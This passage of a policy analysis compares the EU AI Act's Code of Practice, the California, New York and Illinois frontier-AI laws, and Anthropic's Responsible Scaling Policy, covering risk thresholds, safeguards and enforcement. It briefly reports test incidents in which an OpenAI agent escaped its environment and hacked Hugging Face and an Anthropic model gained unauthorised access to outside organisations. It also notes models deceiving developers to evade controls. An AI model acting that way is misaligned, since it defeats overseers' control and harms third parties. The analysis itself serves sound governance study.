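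The Code is stricter than Koessler and colleagues' proposal about what a company must do next. Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must reduce them before proceeding by adding safeguards and, where necessary, restricting, delaying or recalling the model. It must then repeat the assessment.

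The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for three kinds of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example if users find better ways to use it. The assessment may be wrong because the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. Safeguards may fail, or attackers may get round them.

The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. It suggests that companies consider how accurate similar assessments were in the past, which is sensible because a company whose earlier estimates were too low should leave a larger margin. But few records of past errors exist for AI, so for now the margin is largely a matter of judgement.

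Suppose Alder's developer sets its biology tier at the point where a third of novices can complete a certain laboratory procedure with the model's help. In a trial, 25% succeed. The developer adds ten percentage points in case the test was too weak, which brings the estimate to 35%, so it treats Alder as having reached the tier. If such a model is unacceptable under the developer's framework without further safeguards, the developer must add them and reassess Alder before release.

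A competitor also follows an automatic rule, gets the same 25% and uses the same margin, but has set its tier at half of novices. Its model stays below the tier, so the company can release it without further safeguards.

### Who chooses the line and the safeguards

Under the Code, the duty to act is automatic, but the company chooses the risk threshold that triggers it. CSET sees some value in this because the company at least has to set its limits in advance. AI Frontiers would have regulators set limits on acceptable risk, as they do in aviation, but concedes that this is hard for every risk while AI risk management is so immature.

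A company can also change its limits. Measure 1.3 lets it update its framework if it explains the change in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. The framework must remain state of the art, so the company would need a reason to loosen a tier, but it doesn't need permission. The earlier tier therefore remains binding only if the AI Office reads the changelog and objects.

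Several requirements make it harder for a company to choose a convenient threshold for acceptable risk. Before release, the company must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision, describes its safety margins and identifies conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions give the AI Office something specific to watch for. If Alder's developer had assumed that only ten groups a year would attempt an attack, intelligence that there were thirty should prompt a reassessment.

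Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. After release, the company must give such evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. This makes it harder for a company to get a low capability score by testing half-heartedly. Other outsiders see much less. CSET notes that companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only under limited conditions.

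The company also chooses most of its safeguards. The Code requires only that they be appropriate and robust enough against attack, though it gives examples, such as filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests and limiting access to vetted users. The Code is more prescriptive about security. An appendix lists protections, and a company that departs from them must achieve the same objectives in another way. This resembles the mixed approach that Caputo and colleagues suggested. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

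### A voluntary code under a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it complies with Article 55 by "alternative adequate means", unless it follows an official European standard. When the Code came out, Meta said it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support. The Commission now says that most of the relevant companies have signed.

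Signing is attractive because it makes compliance easier to prove. CSET and AI Frontiers both call this a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 uses that term only for official standards. Under the article, companies "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. The difference could matter if the Commission thought a signatory had set its tiers too high. The signatory would have a good argument that it had followed the agreed process, but Article 55 doesn't guarantee that the argument would succeed.

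The explicit rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk appears in the Code, not in Article 55. A company that does not follow the Code could therefore design a different process, perhaps one with no tiers. It would still struggle to defend releasing a model whose risks it had itself found unacceptable, because the Act requires mitigation, but it might have more room to argue about when a risk becomes unacceptable.

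### A regime written for a few developers

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter published a warning alongside it. They had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, because the Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models. The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 is consistent with those estimates.

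Hundreds of models need not mean hundreds of companies. Ten companies with 16 models each would fit both figures. One framework can serve all of a company's models, and the Code lets companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The greater problem is for a company whose model passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP long after the leaders' models did. It could face a process meant for OpenAI even though others have already made all of its model's abilities widely available.

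The drafters proposed four remedies. The Commission could raise the threshold, create a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, use thresholds based on something other than compute, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

Raising the threshold is the simplest option, and Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. A higher threshold would reduce the workload, but the Commission would then have to designate any dangerous older models one by one.

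A faster way to contest the presumption would handle individual models better, but it fits awkwardly with Article 52, which lets a model leave the class only "exceptionally". If most models above the threshold were harmless, removals would have to be routine. Capability thresholds would avoid this problem but would require tests that developers cannot easily manipulate.

The Commission could announce enforcement priorities without changing the Act. But its *General FAQ* on the guidelines for these models says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that relied on the Commission's leniency could not be sure that a court, or a later Commission, would agree.

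The drafters also backed a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. Sometime before August 2026, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A staff of that size may struggle to challenge tiers and estimates that differ from company to company.

### The other track starts from a list of uses

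The Act's second track covers "high-risk" AI systems. Some are parts of products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Others have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and law enforcement. The Commission must review this list every year. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would fall outside all of the Act's risk categories and face no requirements.

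Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts job applications into a standard format might qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks the applicants would not. Listed systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

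| | General-purpose models | Systems on the Annex III list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First screen | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | Intended use |
| Way out | Convince the Commission that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk | Document why the system poses no significant risk |
| Later assessment | Under the Code, a risk estimate and a comparison with the company's own criteria | A risk management system |
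| What the developer must do | Reduce the risk until it judges it acceptable, mostly by means it chooses | Meet requirements in the law, such as keeping logs and enabling human oversight |

In the Annex III track, legislators made the main risk judgement in advance for whole groups of systems, and a developer's own assessment can only remove duties. In the general-purpose track, legislators judged only which models deserve attention, and the developer's assessment determines how much the developer must do. Article 6(3) lets developers of Annex III systems act on a low risk estimate without first persuading a regulator, though an authority can check the documents later. This lighter procedure is easier to defend for a formatting tool than for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because the possible harm is smaller and an authority can correct a mistake after release.

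The requirements for Annex III systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late, and the Commission proposed delaying the requirements by up to 16 months. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says some users of Annex III systems must start to assess the effects on fundamental rights on 2 December 2027, which matches the full delay. For AI in regulated products, the Commission proposed moving the date from 2 August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest.

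### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice". If talks are not enough, it can demand information, evaluate a model, require mitigation, or seek to have the model restricted or withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AI Frontiers doubts that this is enough to deter AI companies, many of which spend far more than they earn. Losing the EU market may be a more serious threat to them.

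The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers. The questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, responses to outside safety recommendations, and monitoring of a model's use after release. Some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

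The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

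In November, the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, though this may slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so it has not yet publicly found that either company broke the law.

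The Commission acted after something had gone wrong, and nothing in these reports suggests that a risk estimate crossing a threshold prompted its inquiries. The risk assessments still matter, because the Commission can now ask whether the companies considered an escape during testing, how likely they thought it was and what margin they left. An incident gives a regulator a rare chance to compare an estimate with an outcome, although one escape cannot show whether a low probability estimate was wrong.

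In an open letter, three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urge the Commission to go further and use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify companies' compute figures and evaluation results.

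### Whether the Act covers testing before release

Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. Those who think it does not apply point to the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(8) separately excludes such work from the scope of the Act. AI Frontiers had already warned in 2025 that models used only inside a company would fall outside the Code, and called this a crucial gap for risks from loss of control.

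Article 55 supports reading the Act to cover unreleased models, because it requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The Code likewise covers development before and after release. The notification rule also supports this reading. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which may be well before release. It would be strange for the Act to impose that duty if unreleased models were entirely outside its scope.

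The Commission appears to favour the broader reading. Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

As a compromise, the exemption could cover a model while it remains a research project, but a company that released the model would have to show that it had also assessed the risks from its development. This would give both parts of the text some meaning. But it would leave out a model that the company never releases, however dangerous it was to test, and for released models the check could come after the harm had occurred.

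The answer determines when the Code's rule against proceeding takes legal effect. If the rule applies during development, a company that finds an unacceptable risk of escape must fix the problem before it continues testing. If the rule applies only at release, the company can keep running the model internally, and the AI Act would not require it to add safeguards until it wanted to sell the model in the EU.

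## California, New York and Illinois: published plans in place of required safeguards

A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice must not proceed with a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but none contains such a rule. The laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, so what a company must do about a dangerous model depends mostly on its plan.

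California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect the same day, but its main duties begin a year later. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few large developers could afford to avoid all three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

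### A compute threshold and a revenue test

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Alder, with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is well below that threshold. The law's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the main penalty clauses in California and New York name only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would face no fine under them.

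New York and Illinois use the same two tests. New York's original act also had a test of more than $100 million in compute costs. The amended act published by the New York State Senate has no cost test, though *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives the $100 million figure.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the revenue test, arguing that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build models as risky as those of large ones. The governor's working group had also cautioned against generic tests of a developer's size. Legislators still wanted to spare smaller companies, though they conceded in the law's findings that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

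### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
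- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but none for probability. An attack that kills a thousand people is easily severe enough, but if the chance of one is 1 in 5,000 per year, the company must decide whether that risk is "material", and a court might later disagree.

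The definition is clearer about the baseline. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A company can therefore discount a recipe that appears in a textbook, but not one available only from a competitor's chatbot. This partly addresses the steady rise in total risk that Raman and colleagues warned about.

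### What developers must publish and report

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

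The plan is called a "frontier AI framework". In California, it must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations based on assessment results, and reviews those mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also cover security, outside assessors and risks from internal use. The state doesn't set the thresholds or choose the mitigations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

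The New York and California frameworks differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California asks only how they "approach" it. New York's attorney general may therefore find it a little easier to challenge a vague framework.

New York also bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has paid its share of the regulator's costs and filed a disclosure statement covering matters such as its owners and contact details. This is the only outright ban in the act, and it applies regardless of how dangerous the model is.

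### What a company must do when it finds a high risk

Suppose Alder's developer now has revenue of $2 billion and trains a successor, Birch, with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In a trial, 40% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with Birch's help, and the company concludes that the risk of a mass-casualty attack is high.

SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of this assessment and its results by the time it releases Birch. If it has assessed the risks of using Birch internally, it must send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. It must also keep any commitments in its own framework that apply to a model like Birch. Beyond that, SB 53 does not require the company to add a safeguard, delay the release or ask anyone's permission.

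A high risk estimate also does not count as a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. So OpenAI would probably not have to report an escape like the one that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, unless its agent had deceived the company in this way.

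California law protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation if they warn the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no rule. However, SB 53 does not give the attorney general power to block a release after such a warning. New York dropped its whistleblower protections from the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

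The ban on materially false or misleading statements should deter a company from publishing a risk estimate it doesn't believe. The ban is less useful against optimistic assumptions, such as a low guess at the number of attackers, because it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law

Suppose the developer's framework commits it to offering a model only to vetted customers if a third of novices can complete the procedure with the model's help. Birch's result of 40% is above this threshold. If the company releases Birch to everyone anyway, it breaks California law. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". New York's penalty clause also covers this failure.

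Illinois will also require companies to comply with their frameworks. Levi and colleagues do not list breaking a framework among their examples of punishable failures, but a breach should at least become public. The auditor must explain every way the company departed from the law, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These laws can therefore turn a voluntary threshold into an automatic trigger, but only if the company has made a firm promise. If the framework had said that the company would "consider further safeguards" at this level, the company could have considered them, rejected them and lawfully released Birch. This gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since precise commitments are the easiest to break. Anthropic's framework has moved from fixed triggers towards published judgement, as the next section explains.

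A company must describe its thresholds and mitigations in its framework, so a framework that omitted them would probably not comply. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, identifies how detailed a framework should be as one of the choices California still faces.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. A large developer with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. If a four-month delay cut its sales over that period by even a tenth, it would lose about $17 million. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. California's attorney general could perhaps count several violations in one release, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them.

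A developer that doesn't follow its own framework also risks damage to its reputation and other lawsuits. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave duties and remedies under other laws in place, so victims of a disaster might use the violation as evidence that the developer was careless.

### The company can move its own threshold

A company can avoid violating its framework by rewriting it. All three states require the company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Birch's developer would not need anyone's approval to raise its threshold from a third of novices to half, explain why, and release the model without vetting customers.

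It is unclear which framework applies in the meantime. Suppose the company changes its threshold on Monday, releases Birch on Tuesday and publishes the new framework four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with the framework on its website. The company could reply that the law gives it 30 days to publish. The EU's Code leaves a gap of only five business days.

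A public change is still better than a secret exception, because journalists, competitors and the company's own staff can compare the two versions. The company is also not allowed to give a misleading account of how it manages catastrophic risk. But setting a threshold in advance achieves little if the company can loosen it after seeing Birch's results. Legislators could fix this by applying a looser threshold only to models whose testing begins after the company publishes that threshold.

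### The release bans that lawmakers removed

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut the model down. They would also have had to hire independent auditors. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence, and the attorney general could have sought a court order to stop a violation.

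The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 similarly banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Neither ban depended on a numerical estimate. The developer would first judge whether a risk was "unreasonable", and a court might later do the same. The ban applied automatically to any risk found unreasonable, but that finding required judgement. A court could have stopped an obviously reckless release without knowing whether the risk was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. But a developer with a borderline model could not have been sure whether releasing it was legal.

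In his veto message, Newsom argued that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

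The first objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test that leaves out more developers. The much lighter consequences for covered developers better explain why he signed it. A screen that selects the wrong models does less harm if their developers only have to publish documents, as Heim and Koessler argued.

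SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. According to the Assembly committee, lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by:

- removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million
- taking away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers
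- narrowing some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the original article with one based largely on California's SB 53. It removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

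Illinois restored one of the missing requirements, the annual audit. Auditors will check whether a company complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. This is valuable because outsiders would otherwise depend heavily on the company's own account. But a company with a very permissive framework could pass the audit by following it.

### The arguments over SB 53

Anthropic supported SB 53, preferring disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It said SB 53 would legally require practices that leading companies had already adopted, and argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is a good argument for making those practices compulsory, but it does not show that they are sufficient.

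The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations would not drop their opposition without further changes. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments could steal the risk assessments that companies send to the state. The law partly addresses these concerns by letting companies redact published documents and by exempting the internal-use assessments from public records requests.

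These groups wanted California to regulate AI under a "risk-based framework for all frontier models", regardless of the developer's size. That could mean more regulation for small developers, although the groups also wanted lighter penalties.

### Whether disclosure produces the evidence that triggers need

The strongest argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows where to set a mandatory trigger. *Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer led, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies reveal what they know and having government bodies check their claims.

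According to the report, SB 53 is a critical first step, but California will also need a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. The report also describes how some dangers went from hypothetical to documented within a year of the law's passage, including models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

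Its contributors know the subject well but are not detached from it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group that recommended "trust but verify", now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

A future rule that used risk estimates to trigger mandatory mitigations would need records that let a regulator compare those estimates with what happened later. SB 53 provides some of these records. The Office of Emergency Services will receive both incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, so it could check whether a company later had to report an event it had called unlikely.

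The law leaves out much of the other evidence that would help. Companies can estimate a risk by any method and describe it in words or numbers, so their estimates are hard to compare. Near misses usually go unreported, although Koessler and colleagues considered them among the most useful data to collect. The public will see only anonymised, combined information about incidents, in reports due from 1 January 2027. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois will at least require companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

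California could fix most of this without requiring any mitigations. It could require companies to state a probability range for a few standard scenarios and to report escapes from test environments even when nobody is hurt. If disclosure is meant to lead to better rules, these seem like the most important things to disclose.

### The cost of waiting

The main objection to disclosure-first regulation is that a company can legally publish an alarming risk assessment and release the model on the same day. In the earlier hypothetical example of a $70 million safeguard, having no trigger is cheaper only if a trigger would wrongly restrict about three or more low-risk models for every dangerous one it caught.

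With the narrow screen described earlier, the trigger wrongly restricted about one low-risk model for each dangerous one, so it was clearly worth having. With the wide screen, it wrongly restricted just over three, which made it slightly worse than having no trigger. The state laws have a narrow screen, so their lack of any required safeguard is harder to justify. But the calculation assumes that assessments are right about 90% of the time, and real ones may be much less accurate.

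Disclosure could still lead companies to act voluntarily, because few would want to be seen ignoring a frightening result they had published. This pressure is weaker when a vague or heavily redacted summary makes it hard for readers to tell that a result is frightening.

SB 53 also has no mechanism for strengthening duties as evidence improves. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, but it reviews which models and developers the law covers, not what they must do. Any new duty requires new legislation, such as AB 1, a December 2026 bill that would add evaluators inside companies and strengthen enforcement, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

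New York may regulate frameworks more directly. In May 2026, Senator Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) in the New York State Senate. It would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult developers and researchers, and review the standards every year to account for new science and incidents. Companies would probably still write their own thresholds, but the state could reject any that were too permissive.

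## Anthropic's scaling policy: from fixed triggers to published judgement

California, New York and Illinois leave thresholds and safeguards largely to each company's own framework, so it matters how well companies keep their own commitments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the longest record. Its Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of automatic triggers. The current version relies mostly on published risk assessments and the judgement of the company's leaders.

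### Capabilities paired with safeguards

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first policy loosely on the US biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) described a set of model capabilities and the safeguards they would require. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication.

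Anthropic promised to protect the weights of an ASL-3 model from criminals and other non-state attackers, and not to release the model until thorough expert testing found no risk of catastrophe. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training or delay the release. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk, because a competitor's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own acceptable.

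In October 2024, after a year, Anthropic changed some of the policy's details. It stopped committing to specific tests and dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its models and the next threshold, because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It also decided that the self-replication abilities it had first listed did not justify ASL-3, and would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses under the first version, such as a round of tests that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

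### A threshold the company could not rule out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment of any model that was notably more capable than the last one assessed. This meant a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. If Anthropic could not then show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" that threshold.

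Anthropic acted on this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that they were necessary. These included classifiers, separate AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

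This kind of trigger works even when the measurement is inconclusive, but it produces many false alarms. In the earlier example of noisy estimates, the trigger was a yearly risk of 0.1%, and an estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. A developer could then rule out a risk above 0.1% only if its estimate was below 0.01%. This stricter rule cuts the chance of missing the dangerous model from 22% to less than 1%, but raises the chance of a false alarm for the low-risk model from 19% to 78%.

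The value of that trade depends on the cost of the safeguard. At $70 million a year, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if there is at most about one low-risk model for each dangerous one. At $20 million, the safeguard would be worth having even on the low-risk model, so false alarms would do no harm. ASL-3 seems to have been affordable, since Anthropic (2026) says it could implement the safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It also says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers.

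Anthropic also narrowed the required safeguards that month. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. The company argued that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from many users getting around the classifiers. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic changed the standard shortly before it would have had to meet it.

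A trigger can make a company install a safeguard, but someone still has to check that the safeguard works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post about the company document of the same name, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its past rating of chemical and biological risk accordingly. The post also notes that Anthropic rated no risk in the document higher than "low".

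### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3. It first cited the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

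Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But it found that ambiguous results made a weak case for action, and that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Finally, it doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

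These problems are worse in combination. A rule that treats a threshold as crossed when there is doubt is easy to follow if the company can implement the required safeguards. But if the next level requires security that no company can achieve, the same rule could force a company to stop work because of evidence it considers inconclusive. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

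On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another threshold in version 2.2, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what crossing the threshold would have required.

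Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected some people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This describes the text fairly, but it also means the original promise to pause was weaker than many readers thought.

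The Centre for the Governance of AI is more ambivalent. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it concludes that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without putting enough in their place.

### What still binds the company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) listed it as the current version on 2 December.

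| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards against basic chemical and biological weapons | Required once Anthropic cannot rule out the threshold | Anthropic must maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Safeguards for more dangerous capabilities | Required, though Anthropic had not defined most of them | Some company plans, with stricter recommendations for the industry |
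| Delaying training or release | Required if safeguards cannot keep risk acceptable | Required only under certain conditions concerning competitors |
| Research on better safeguards | No published roadmap required | Public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review | Outside experts give input | Required for a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model |

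The firmest commitments now concern procedure. Anthropic must publish its Risk Reports, explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, let staff report violations anonymously, and commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed the main procedures. It has more freedom over safeguards. It can depart from those described in a Risk Report as long as it reports noteworthy changes, usually in a later one.

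Anthropic still commits to delaying both development and deployment under two conditions. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

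This leaves out what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic may still delay, as an April 2026 revision made explicit, but the policy no longer requires it to. In 2025, doubt about a model's abilities was enough to require safeguards, whereas doubt about competitors is now enough to release Anthropic from a delay. Anthropic will usually know less about its competitors than about its own models.

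The 2023 footnote has largely gone too. Anthropic can now argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also acknowledge any significant absolute risk. These checks are useful, but they don't stop total risk from rising.

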